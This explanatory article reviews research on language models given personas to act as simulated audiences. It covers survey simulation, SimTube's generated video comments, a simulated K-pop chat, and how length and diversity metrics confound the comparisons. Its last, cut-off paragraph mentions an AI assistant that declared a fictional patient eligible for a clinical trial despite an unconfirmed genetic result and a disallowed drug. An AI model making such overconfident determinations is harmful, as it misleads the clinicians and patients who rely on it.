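# Language Models Given Personas as Simulated Audiences

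## What a simulated audience is and how it is built

A simulated audience is a set of responses that a language model writes to one piece of content, each in the role of a different reader or viewer. Someone then reads these responses as the reactions of a group. Video creators, writers, designers and survey researchers use simulated audiences to get reactions before they publish, or when real respondents would cost too much. The model's prompt describes each imagined reader or viewer with a persona, a text that gives the person's background, tastes or manner.

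In an invented example, a cook has filmed a three-minute video on making lentil soup in a small kitchen, and she wants comments before she posts it. She gives a model a summary of the video and three personas, and the model writes a comment as each one. The first, a blunt retired school cook of 68 who likes exact measures, complains that "a handful" of lentils is not an exact amount and that the salt went in too early. The second, a student of 20 with a shared kitchen and little money, asks what the whole pot cost. The third, a marathon runner of 35 who keeps two dogs, says the soup is good fuel before a long run and that the dogs would love it too. Without a persona, the same model's comment praises the clear steps and suggests putting the ingredients on screen.

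The age, the job and the dogs are persona attributes, the individual details that make up a persona. Persona conditioning means having the model respond as the person described. The comment about the ingredients is the no-persona baseline, which the same model wrote for the same task without a persona. The cook needs it for comparison because the model might have written some of what is in her three viewers' comments even without the personas.

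### How a persona changes the text

The model receives the instruction, the content and the persona as one stretch of text and continues it one word or part of a word at a time. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example. After "Can you come", "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", the odds reverse. A persona works in the same way on a larger scale. The model draws a response r from a probability distribution P(r | i, c, b), where i is the instruction, c the content and b the persona. Replacing the school cook with the student changes only b, which makes questions about money more likely and remarks about salt less likely. The model's associations between students and money come from its training. The persona makes some of those associations more likely to appear in the response, but it adds no facts about any actual student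 beyond what it states.

A whole audience also needs a mix of personas. Argyle and colleagues, who were simulating votes, write the share of a vote V in a population as the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backgrounds B. The model supplies P(V | B), how people of a given background would vote, and whoever builds the audience supplies P(B), how common each background is. If the builder chooses thirty students, the audience will ask about money however good the model is.

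The usual procedure treats each call to the model as one person drawn from the group that the persona describes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its leading example, a model gave the same answer in all 200 repeated calls, although it correctly put the distribution of answers at 70 to 30 when asked. Repeated calls with one persona may therefore produce a single opinion many times instead of the range of opinions in the group.

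Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded attributes of one respondent to the European Social Survey. They had two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 attitude questions that the same respondent had answered. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for the profile, as estimated from the human data, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the respondent's own answer. Real people's own answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile. The product of 0.59 and 0.44 is 0.26, so nearly all of Gemini's 0.28 correlation with the individual is what it would get from aiming at the profile's average. Running the same persona again did not recover the differences between people who share a profile, since it added variation equal to only 12% of the human variation that the profile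 leaves unexplained.

### Two origins: chatbots and surveys

Dialogue researchers began using personas to give chatbots a stable character. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid online workers to invent 1,155 characters, each described in at least five short sentences such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." They told the workers not to describe themselves, so the characters don't represent real people. Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing one character, producing the 10,907 dialogues of the Persona-Chat dataset. In an early trial, the players talked too much about their characters, so the researchers reminded them to ask their partners questions as well.

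The models of 2018 were far weaker than today's, but giving a persona to one kind, which picked its replies from a stock of existing ones, already made its character easier to recognise. Chat partners chose the right profile out of two 81% of the time, against 59% without a persona. Their ratings for consistency barely changed, from 3.36 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, and their ratings for how engaging the model was fell from 3.88 to 3.50.

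Argyle and colleagues used personas to simulate survey respondents. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, they wrote a first-person backstory with items such as race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then measured how likely GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, was to complete a sentence about the person's vote with each candidate's name. For 2016, the average probability of a Trump vote was 0.432, compared with a share of 0.477 among the real respondents. The simulated vote matched the person's reported vote in 87% of cases, but the backstories included party and ideology, which made votes easier to predict. Among independents, the match was 62% in 2016 and 53% in 2020, hardly better than guessing.

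Argyle and colleagues called the method silicon sampling and saw it as a way to try out hypotheses before paying for human respondents. They cautioned that it does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual, and the European results support this. Stronger models have not closed the gap between simulated and human groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of running the method on GPT-5.4, and the samples from both still diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

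### Where personas come from

The simplest way to get a persona is to have the user describe the viewer she has in mind. This tailors the feedback to the audience she wants, but it also carries over any mistaken beliefs she has about that audience. If she has only a few facts, a model can supply the rest. One prompt in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) gives the model a person's sex, age, education and income and has it write a description of 120 to 150 words, with a name, hobbies, a most memorable experience and a current life goal. The result reads like a description of a real person, but only the sex, age, education and income come from data.

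Personas can also come ready-made from a dataset. *SimTube* (Hung, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a system that writes comments on unpublished videos, offers creators both options and takes its ready-made personas from Persona-Chat. Larger datasets now exist. *Polypersona* (2025) started with 200,000 of the billion personas that Tencent AI Lab had curated from web data and narrowed them to several thousand. A large dataset gives variety, but it may not resemble any particular audience, and researchers often don't address this. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used personas. A third used an existing dataset unchanged, and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

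The third source is what an audience has already written. *Proxona* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) groups the comments on a YouTube channel by the traits that a model infers from them, then turns each group into a persona meant to represent a plausible type of viewer rather than copy a real one. This bases the personas on the channel's own audience but leaves out people who watch and never comment.

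Inferring people from what they leave online is also error-prone, as a test on surveys suggests. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had a model write personas from movie reviews and from shopping histories, guess each person's demographics, and then answer survey questions for the matching group. They scored the results by total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real distribution, so lower is better. On the General Social Survey, a large US survey, personas from movie reviews scored 0.169, the same as giving the model no description at all. Personas from shopping histories scored 0.163, and giving the model a single fact, such as "You are Male", scored 0.151. On other surveys, the personas built from online behaviour sometimes did very slightly better. The researchers mainly blame wrong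 guesses about demographics, which put personas into the wrong groups; with accurate assignment, the match improved substantially. Comments on a channel come from the audience being simulated, so personas built from them may be more accurate than these results suggest.

The fourth source is the record of a real person. This can be a short card, as in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (2026), where each card summarizes the profile of one person who had rated images. For the much more detailed records in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, producing transcripts of about 6,500 words. A model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current revision) then predicted each person's answers to General Social Survey questions that were not in the prompt.

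| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The second row matters most for simulated audiences, because most personas amount to about a paragraph. Even though the real person wrote the paragraph in this case, it closed only about 2% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency. Interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of the gap. Records of individuals can therefore contain real information about them, but they need far more detail than a character sketch, and few video creators have records as detailed as a two-hour interview for each viewer.

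### What people put into a persona

Researchers who prompt language models to write personas request mostly demographic attributes. *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025) collected 83 prompts from 27 research articles and listed every attribute they requested. Of 150 mentions, 78 were demographic, and the prompts in 21 of the 27 articles included at least one such attribute. Age was the most common with 16 mentions, followed by name with 12 and occupation and gender with 11 each. Interests came up five times, hobbies three times and tone of voice once. The average was 5.48 attributes per article, compared with 8.83 in an earlier study of persona templates built from user data.

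In 22 of the articles, researchers prompted the model to create personas, for uses such as counsellor training, storytelling and climate communication. Only seven articles used personas to predict something. The counts are therefore better evidence of what researchers think belongs in a description of a person than of what helps a model comment on a video. The habit also appears in the 63 papers that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, where the most frequent attributes were gender, age, and race or ethnicity. Of those papers, 43% aimed at an undifferentiated general population.

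These may not be the useful attributes. *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and Collier that personas helped modestly when their attributes were relevant to the judgment, and little when those attributes explained little of the variation among people. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, the attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the model's answer. This suggests that a persona for the soup video should include how much the viewer cooks and what she can spend, while her age would probably make little difference.

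### What there is to judge in a comment

Tone is the manner of a comment, such as blunt or warm, and depth is how much detail and reasoning it contains. Relevance is how closely it concerns the content. Mentioning the dogs makes the runner's comment less relevant, while the school cook's complaint about the salt is relevant whether or not he is right.

Believability is how plausible human judges find it that a comment came from a real audience member. Detectability is how accurately a program trained as a classifier can tell generated text from human text. A comment can be believable and still detectable, because a classifier may pick up patterns in wording that no reader notices.

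Fidelity is how closely simulated responses match what the real people or groups described say or do. In the earlier example, a student asks what the pot of soup cost, and most judges would accept that as a real comment. But if the cook's actual viewers are mainly parents who cook for five and want to know whether the soup freezes, the comment is wrong about the audience, even though it is believable and relevant. If the cook adds a price list because of it, she has answered a question that her viewers did not have.

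Argyle and colleagues measured the same split. They showed 2,873 people lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, some written by human partisans and some by GPT-3 playing a partisan. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists. But they guessed the writer's party correctly from 60.1% of the human lists and only 52.8% of the GPT-3 lists, so the GPT-3 lists lacked some of what identifies a real partisan.

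A response is consistent if it agrees with its persona and with what the same simulated person has already said. Zhang and colleagues gave their raters "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. Persona drift is a departure from the persona that builds up gradually over a conversation.

"Engagement" has three meanings in this literature, and a result about one is not evidence about the others. It can mean how involving a reader finds a comment, which is close to what the chat partners in the Persona-Chat study rated. It can mean how absorbed a user feels while working with a simulated audience. It can also mean what a real audience does, such as clicking, voting or watching to the end, which the YouTube creators interviewed by Choi and colleagues followed in their channel statistics.

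## Video comments written with and without personas

In November 2024, Hung and colleagues published an early direct test of how personas affect simulated comments. Their system, SimTube, shows creators simulated comments on a video before it goes online. They had it write comments with and without personas, and compared both with real YouTube comments. The models in SimTube are now far out of date, and newer ones might score differently. The comparison still shows how length can confound such a test. The comments with personas were more than twice as long as those without personas, which makes it hard to tell what the persona itself contributed.

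### From a video to thirty comments

SimTube first turns the video into text. Whisper, a speech recognition model, transcribes the speech and timestamps each line. The system also pastes four consecutive frames into a single image, laid out like a comic strip, so that LLaVA-NeXT 13B, a model built for still images, can follow movement. LLaVA-NeXT uses each strip and the dialogue at that moment to write a caption for one second of video. One caption from a cooking video describes a hand scooping flour out of a plastic bag into a glass bowl. Another language model reads the captions and transcript in order and condenses them into a summary and keywords. It could process enough text at once for a video of about 25 minutes.

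The simulated viewers therefore react to a summary, along with the title, description and thumbnail that the creator uploads. If the summary leaves something out, no persona can comment on it. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that SimTube does not yet cover visual effects, audio enhancements or editing techniques, which a creator with a rough cut can still change.

In early tests, the researchers had the model write comments from a summary alone. The comments were informative and helpful, but their opinions varied too little, so the researchers added personas from Persona-Chat, a collection of invented characters that Zhang and colleagues had made for chatbots. The researchers count over 8,000 personas in their copy, but Zhang and colleagues had commissioned only 1,155, so the copy probably repeats many of them.

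To choose among the personas, SimTube uses an embedding model. This turns each persona, and the video's keywords, into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system then computes the cosine similarity between a persona's vector p and the keywords' vector k:

cos(p, k) = (p · k) / (|p| |k|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. SimTube ranks the personas by this number and keeps the top 30. For the lentil soup video, personas that mention cooking would rank high, and the marathon runner with two dogs would probably be cut. Hung and colleagues added this filter because irrelevant personas usually led to poor comments. But it leaves an audience of people who already like the subject, which is of little use to a creator who wants to know how a newcomer would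 react to her video.

In the last step, SimTube instructs the model to write like a YouTube commenter and gives it real YouTube comments as examples, the information about the video and the chosen personas. SimTube initially produces 30 comments. About 70% appear directly under the video, and the rest are replies from new personas to randomly chosen existing comments. Each commenter gets a random name and icon. The creator can reply to any comment, and the persona that wrote it answers within about ten seconds. She can also write her own persona and get a comment from it.

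### What the raters thought

For the main test, Hung and colleagues chose eight YouTube videos, each from a different genre, and recruited 25 raters through Upwork, a freelancing site. The raters scored comments on seven-point scales for relevance, believability and helpfulness. Believability meant how likely users would be to find a comment credible, and helpfulness meant how far it could give the creator valuable feedback or new ideas. Each form covered one video and 30 comments. The raters watched the video first, and their scores counted only if they could summarise it and answered at least 80% of a quiz correctly. The real comments were a random sample from the 1,000 most popular English comments under each video.

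| | With persona | Without persona | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5.25 | 5.31 | 4.30 |
| Believability | 5.29 | 5.18 | 4.40 |
| Helpfulness | 5.21 | 4.72 | 4.19 |
| Average length (characters) | 233 | 98 | 108 |

The persona comments scored significantly higher than the real ones on all three scales. The no-persona comments did so on relevance and believability, but not on helpfulness. The persona and no-persona comments did not differ significantly from each other.

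Most of the lead over real comments on relevance and believability therefore came from the language model and the rest of the system, not the personas. The no-persona comments scored slightly higher than the persona comments on relevance. Helpfulness is the only scale where personas may have mattered. Persona comments scored 0.49 points higher on it than no-persona comments, which is about half their lead over real comments. With only eight videos and a correction for multiple comparisons, the test could have missed a real difference of that size, so the study doesn't establish whether personas make comments more helpful.

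Hung and colleagues also measured relevance automatically. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 score each comment from 0 to 100 against a summary of the video, and they counted how many of the comment's words also appear in that summary. The generated comments generally scored higher on both measures. They used two models because models tend to favour their own writing, but this precaution may not be enough. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, found that OpenAI's o1 rated its own feedback on students' answers higher than human experts did, and they cite research suggesting that this bias persists when a different model does the rating.

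Another, simpler problem with the automatic scores is that they probably exaggerate how much more relevant the generated comments are. SimTube writes its comments from a summary, so they are likely to resemble another summary of the same video. A real viewer may be responding to two seconds of the video that no summary mentions. The result doesn't depend on the automatic scores, though, because human raters who had watched the whole video also found the generated comments more relevant.

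### More believable than real comments

The average of 4.40 reflects the raters' idea of what a credible comment looks like. Many real comments don't fit that idea, so generated comments could seem more believable. A rater who knew which comments real people had written would have found all of those credible.

One of the eight videos followed a piece of garlic bread to the edge of space. A real viewer joked that this is why aliens hate people, because we seem to offer them garlic bread and then take it back. Raters gave the joke 3.86 for believability. They gave 5.75 to a generated comment that asked who else was there to find out whether the bread tasted any different, and 5.89 to another that praised the adventurous spirit of the experiment and ended with a hashtag. The alien joke is clumsy and a bit hard to follow. The generated comments are fluent and stay close to the video, which is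 probably what people look for when judging whether a comment is credible.

SimTube's comments scored higher than the real ones, which scored near 4.4 for believability and 4.3 for relevance. A faithful sample of what viewers write should have scored about the same, so the higher scores are evidence that the simulated audience differs from the real one in ways raters like. The difference may suit a creator who wants readable suggestions, but it makes the comments a less reliable guide to what viewers will write.

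The first creator needs believability and the second needs fidelity. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) calls these surface plausibility and operational validity. SimTube's raters could judge only believability.

The choice of real comments also matters. Hung and colleagues observe that popular comments are often short, and some are pure praise. Online commenters also tend to offer opinions and jokes, whereas SimTube is designed to give advice the creator can act on, so the helpfulness ratings often compared comments written for different purposes. Comments from test viewers whom the creator had asked for criticism would have been harder to beat.

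In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, a later and much larger study, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected over 2 million comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019, when language models were unlikely to have written any of them. They then used 35 models to generate comments on the same videos, matching the lengths of the human comments. Annotators rated sets of ten comments for 30 of the videos and gave the human sets the highest marks for naturalness and authenticity.

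Where SimTube used personas, Tripto and colleagues steered some of the comments towards particular topics or moods, and they asked different questions. Their annotators also judged a whole set of comments at once, which makes sameness easier to notice than scoring each comment separately. Any of these differences, or the control for length, could explain the opposite result.

### Length as a rival explanation

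SimTube's persona comments were 2.4 times as long as its no-persona comments, so length is a confound. If people rate longer comments as more helpful, the gap of 0.49 points might have little to do with the personas.

Chen and colleagues describe a test by Wan and Chen in which four student researchers compared 16 pairs of human and GPT-3.5 feedback on physics answers. The students rated the two equally correct but found the model's feedback more helpful, perhaps because the human feedback was usually shorter.

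*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found the same association in a much larger set of ratings, covering 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among responses to the same prompt, length was more strongly associated with the rating than any other measured feature. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average. People also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. This is a correlation, and better responses may need more words. But better models writing more doesn't fully explain it, because the association also appeared, at 1.84 points, when people compared two responses from the same model.

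An experiment in *tAIfa* (2025), a paper on automated feedback for teams, deliberately varied message length. Participants rated the shortest messages lowest. They rated medium-length messages highest when the feedback was for an individual, and long messages highest when it was for the whole team.

Length is a plausible explanation for the helpfulness gap, although none of these studies asked people to rate video comments, where a long text may look out of place. Length cannot explain all of SimTube's results, because the no-persona comments were slightly shorter than the real ones but were rated a full point higher on relevance and 0.78 higher on believability.

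One likely reason a persona makes comments longer is that it gives the model more to write about, such as the viewer's job or home town as well as the video. Schwager and colleagues measured the effect on a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which had to predict how 650 users of X would reply to a post. Its replies were 4.4 times as long as the real ones when it had no information about the user, and 4.9 times as long when it had a biography. When the model saw the user's earlier replies instead, the ratio fell to 1.1, and adding the biography did not change it.

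The biography brought the predicted reply closer in meaning to the real one, reducing the distance from 0.615 to 0.513 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. So a description of a person can improve a reply's content and still make its length less realistic. SimTube's prompt included examples of real comments, which may be why its no-persona comments were about the normal length. Unlike in the test on X, the examples did not keep the persona comments short.

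A persona can also help partly by making comments longer. Suppose the student with little money asks what the pot of soup cost and adds that she would freeze half of it. The persona makes her comment longer, and the extra detail is useful to the cook. But the cook didn't need the persona if asking for longer comments would have produced equally useful detail. Extra words about the student's flat wouldn't help the cook.

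Length could also explain differences in depth, which SimTube's raters didn't score. A comment of 233 characters has room for a reason and an example, and one of 98 usually doesn't. A fair test would compare short and long comments both with and without personas, for instance by capping persona comments at 100 characters and asking for no-persona comments of about 230. Hung and colleagues' ratings don't include these conditions.

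### Varied wording, similar meaning

Hung and colleagues added personas to get more variety, which they measured with three standard text metrics on a larger collection of 671 persona comments, 1,141 no-persona comments and 18,338 real ones. The difference in length was even greater in this collection, where persona comments averaged 286 characters, no-persona comments 100 and real comments 86.

Distinct-n measures how much a text repeats its own wording by dividing the number of different n-grams (runs of n words) by the total number of n-grams. For example, the comments "great soup great price" and "great soup nice pot" together have eight words, of which five are different, so their Distinct-1 is 5/8, or 0.625. Separately, they score 0.75 and 1. Longer texts score lower because common words recur, and *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows that scores fall sharply with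 length even when the words come from the same distribution. The usual remedy, which *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) follows, is to cut all texts to the same length before computing the score.

Self-BLEU measures how much the comments in a group repeat one another's phrases. BLEU originally scored machine translations by how many word sequences they shared with a reference text. Self-BLEU scores each comment this way, using the other comments in the group as references, and averages the results.

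BERTScore compares texts by meaning instead of exact words. It uses the vectors that a language model assigns to words in context, so "cheap" and "inexpensive" count as a near match. Researchers often use it to compare a text with a reference, but it can also measure the average similarity between texts in a group, as *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes. A high average means that the comments have similar meanings.

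By these measures, SimTube's persona comments had the most varied wording and the real comments had the most varied meaning. The result for meaning is consistent with a worry a creator would have, that thirty simulated viewers will make the same few points in different words. But some of the variety in the real comments is of little use to her, because Hung and colleagues found some of those comments off-topic.

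The result for wording is weaker than it looks because one of the figures behind it is the average number of different n-grams in a comment, not the ratio. At roughly six characters per word, a persona comment has about 48 words and a no-persona comment about 17, so the persona comment will contain more different words even if its vocabulary is no richer. The researchers also give scores adjusted for length, but dividing by length tends to lower the scores of longer comments.

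Self-BLEU has a related problem with group size. The score for real comments rose as the researchers included more of them, which they suggest happened because some were duplicates. Duplicates are plausible for popular videos, where many people post the same joke, but if every other comment serves as a reference, each comment also has far more chances of a match in a group of 18,338 than in a group of 671. Hung and colleagues therefore also compared groups of equal size.

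Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, came closer to separating the effect of personas from that of length. They gave two models 100 creative-writing tasks, with and without personas, and repeated the test with a word limit based on the length of a human answer. Their n-gram diversity score is the sum of Distinct-1 through Distinct-4, so its maximum is 4. Personas raised the score for the larger model, DeepSeek-V3, from 3.15 to 3.26 without the limit and from 3.32 to 3.38 with it. They barely changed the score for Llama 3.3 70B, although another measure of repetition improved slightly.

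With length controlled, personas still made the wording slightly more varied, at least in the larger model. For DeepSeek-V3, the word limit alone increased variety more than the persona did. Similarity in meaning, measured by BERTScore, hardly changed with a persona in either model. The tasks were not video comments, but as in SimTube, personas made the wording somewhat more varied and left the content much the same.

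After matching lengths and removing duplicates, Tripto and colleagues found that human comments were the most varied in both wording and meaning. In small sets, some of the generated comments were at least as varied as the human ones, but their variety fell faster as the sets grew. A creator who reads only the first thirty simulated comments may therefore overestimate how many different reactions the system can produce.

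### What eight creators thought

The crowd workers judged other people's videos. Hung and colleagues also interviewed eight creators, with one to 13 years of experience, who each brought a finished video or rough cut of their own. The creators used SimTube in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and generally liked it, but they disagreed about the personas.

Three of them found the persona comments engaging and relevant. One, a technology news creator with over 460,000 subscribers, compared them to an audience "resonating strongly with my video". Three others found the comments unrealistic or unnecessary. Some comments contained irrelevant details from a persona, such as a remark about the stock market under a smartphone review or greetings from Nashville under a video about New York.

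Opinions of the no-persona comments were also mixed. Three creators found them concise and focused on the video. The technology creator thought the comments lacked inspiration and engagement, and a maker of street interviews wanted more detail. These complaints are consistent with the no-persona comments being shorter, which the creators could see. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what creators like to read than of what a persona adds.

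The persona comments gave some of the creators ideas. The street interviewer had uploaded a half-finished video about student life, and comments about time management prompted her to explore that theme further. An airline reviewer had covered a budget airline, and a simulated viewer suggested a full-service one. When she asked the simulated viewer to compare the two, the reply gave her the idea for another video. When a creator is looking for ideas, it doesn't matter much whether any real viewer would have made a suggestion, as long as she can judge whether it is good.

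The comments are less useful as a forecast of the audience. The technology creator liked that they expressed opposing views without harshness, since hateful comments can hurt creators, but the lack of harshness also makes them a poor preview of the comments he will actually get. He still preferred feedback from friends or real viewers, because his audience is human. His latest video had received only 126 comments in two days, while SimTube could write over 5,000 for a 20-minute video in one day. Variety falls quickly in larger sets, so most of those 5,000 would probably add little. On the project's website, Hung and colleagues warn that creators who rely on the system too much may conform to the preferences of a simulated audience and become less creative.

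The creators could also write their own personas. One wrote a mother, a critic and an advisor for a video of self-reflection, and found their feedback realistic and suited to her needs. A travel vlogger who had been unconvinced by the ready-made personas described an English-speaking enthusiast for travel in East Asia. This simulated viewer commented that her video made them miss Seoul, and she felt the comment accurately captured her target audience. However, she was comparing it with her own idea of those viewers, which she had also used to write the prompt.

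## How personas make simulated viewers differ from one another

Viewers in a live chat differ in how often they write as well as what they say. Some post every few seconds, and others stay silent until their favourite singer appears. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas could produce such differences in a simulated chat alongside a K-pop performance. The personas made the simulated fans behave very differently from one another but hardly changed how the people watching with them felt.

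### Ten simulated fans at a concert

The video was a four-minute performance from 2019 by LOONA, a twelve-member girl group. The ten simulated fans ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, and worked from text alone. A person had labelled each moment of the video with the section of the song, the members singing and a description of the choreography.

Every eight seconds, the system gives the model a separate prompt for each fan. The prompt contains shared instructions, the fan's persona, the label for the current moment and a note on any highlight, such as a chorus. It also includes a short guide to the mood before, during or after the show, with example messages, as well as the fan's own last six messages and the last ten from the whole chat, including anything the human viewer has typed. The model either produces a message of one to eight words or leaves the fan silent, and the system posts any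 message after a random delay.

Each persona gives a name, age, gender, home city and way of chatting, and seven of the ten include a favourite LOONA member. For the no-persona baseline, Kim and colleagues removed everything except the first name. The shared instructions still described the model as a LOONA fan, so the baseline simulated the same generic fan ten times, with only the first name changing.

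Those ten fans had nearly identical prompts, and they often wrote identical messages. In one session, all ten posted "orbits assemble" at the same time (Orbit is the name of LOONA's fandom). The phrase was one of the example messages, which the shared instructions said not to copy. Each fan also sent about 32 messages, one at every opportunity, although the instructions said "Most of the time, you silently watch."

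With personas, the median gap between the most and least talkative fan in a session was 23 messages, compared with 1 in the baseline. The fans also differed more in message length and in their use of emojis and capital letters. Repeated messages became rarer.

| Simulated fan | When or how the persona has them write | Average messages |
|---|---|---|
| Minji, Gowon fan | Usually silent, reacts when Gowon appears | 9.2 |
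| Lena, Yves fan | Reacts to Yves, otherwise quiet or brief | 11.7 |
| Anna, Heejin fan | Chants Heejin's name when she appears | 20.5 |
| Mateo, Kim Lip fan | Praises beauty and stage presence | 21.6 |
| Ryan, dance enthusiast | Only when the choreography offers something | 26.7 |
| Julia, Choerry fan | Loud, waits for Choerry's big moment | 28.6 |
| Noah, Haseul fan | When the emotion builds | 30.6 |
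| Maya, newcomer | Rarely | 30.8 |
| Terry, expert on the group | Gives short facts, answers newcomers | 31.7 |
| Kei, JinSoul fan | Celebrates everyone with emojis | 31.8 |

Kim and colleagues report the size of these effects as the average difference between the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across sessions. For the gap in message counts, this gives 13.64; researchers often call 0.8 large. But all 11 sessions used the same video, the same ten personas and the same seeds for the model's random choices, so they differed mainly in what the human viewer typed. The result is evidence that these ten personas behave consistently, but another ten might differ much less.

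### Why the newcomer kept typing

Kim and colleagues conclude that identity cues, such as being a lurker who "only breaks for bias" (her favourite member), made fans write less often, while plain instructions about behaviour had little effect. For example, Maya's persona includes "You type rarely", but she still sent an average of 30.8 messages out of a possible 32.

The persona texts don't cleanly separate identity from behaviour, though. Minji's also contains the instruction "Most of the time you say nothing". Her persona and Lena's both set a condition that the model can check, because the label for each moment names the members singing. The word "rarely" sets no such condition. The model makes each decision separately, and the prompt shows Maya's recent messages without their times, so it is hard to tell whether she has already written too much. Noah has a favourite member too, but "when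 the emotion builds" could apply at almost any moment in an emotional performance, and Noah sent 30.6 messages.

A specific, rarely met condition may therefore matter more than identity. Giving Maya the condition "only when Gowon appears" while keeping her a newcomer would test this. Until then, someone building a simulated audience would do better to specify what makes a quiet viewer write than to describe the viewer as quiet.

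Language models in general have trouble staying silent. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that even strong models can produce suitable messages in a conversation but can't tell when to send them. In a group chat, a model has to decide at every moment whether to write, and several research teams now train models to make that decision. Another approach uses one component to decide whether to speak and another to write the message, whereas the K-pop system's model did both in a single response.

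Newer models can often act on a persona without a reminder. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) placed a trait, such as being vegan, among hundreds of other details about a person, then gave the model an everyday task, such as ordering dinner, that never mentioned the trait. Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, passing 84.7% of the tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, passing 50.5%. Chat was the hardest setting for 15 of the models, partly because a scripted partner kept pushing the simulated person to act out of character. The median pass rate for sports interests fell from 66.7% in questionnaires to 34.4% in chat, while the rate for personal values stayed at about 87%.

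Claude Opus 5.5 passed 88.7% of the tasks on media tastes and only 67.5% of those on communication style, but several weaker models did better on communication style. These results therefore don't consistently show that models follow identity better than behaviour. The benchmark's chats also involve a single partner, so they don't test whether a model stays silent at the right times in a crowd.

### What the human viewers noticed

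Eleven Korean K-pop fans watched the performance once without a chat and then once with each simulated audience, in random order. All were fluent in English, the language of the chat, and none belonged to LOONA's fandom. User engagement in the table below combines how absorbed they felt and how usable, attractive and rewarding they found the experience.

| Average rating | With personas | Without personas | p |
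|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the audience | 5.45 | 4.00 | .045 |
| Connectedness to the audience | 3.64 | 3.09 | .516 |
| User engagement | 3.95 | 3.86 | .669 |
| Pleasantness of the feeling | 7.09 | 7.09 | .973 |
| Intensity of the feeling | 6.18 | 6.09 | .893 |
| Feeling of control | 5.55 | 6.00 | .762 |

The evidence that personas made the audience seem more natural is weak. Kim and colleagues made ten comparisons, counting the four components of user engagement, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If personas had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be about 40%. The strictest common correction would require a p-value below .005.

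They also used the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes the two sets of ratings come from different people. The same 11 people gave both, so a paired test would have been more appropriate. It could have produced a lower or higher p-value, depending on how the two ratings were correlated across people.

The two conditions also differed in temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Kim and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.2 in the baseline because at 0.7 the fans without personas copied the example messages even more. The higher temperature made the baseline more varied, so the comparison probably understates the personas' advantage in variety. But it can also produce odd wording, which may have made the baseline seem less natural. Running both conditions at both temperatures would have separated the effect of the personas from the effect of temperature.

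The other ratings didn't change significantly, but that is also inconclusive. Connectedness rose by about half a point, but individual ratings varied too much to tell with only 11 people whether the rise was real. Average engagement and pleasantness were almost the same in both conditions, which makes a large effect on them less likely.

In interviews, eight of the 11 participants said they could not clearly make out individual personalities. They followed the mood of the crowd instead. Kim and colleagues suggest that concert chat works as a collective monologue, in which people call out to the artist and rarely talk to one another. Repetition is normal in such a chat. Participants often described repeated comments and synchronised reactions as realistic, although one thought they made the chat feel more AI-generated. Several felt the presence of an audience even without personas.

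The lack of a shared fandom may also have mattered. One participant could not match the members' names with their faces and did not know what to write. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested neither and plan to repeat the study with LOONA fans. Someone reading comments one at a time would probably notice individual personas more. The creators who tried SimTube, for example, noticed the greetings from Nashville.

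### When personas change the decision

In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used simulated audiences to answer questions from companies and other partners, and repeated some of the simulations without personas. In one case, 800 simulated professionals reviewed the same fictional patient for a clinical trial. An AI assistant had declared the patient eligible, although a genetic result was unconfirmed and the patient was taking a drug the trial did not allow.

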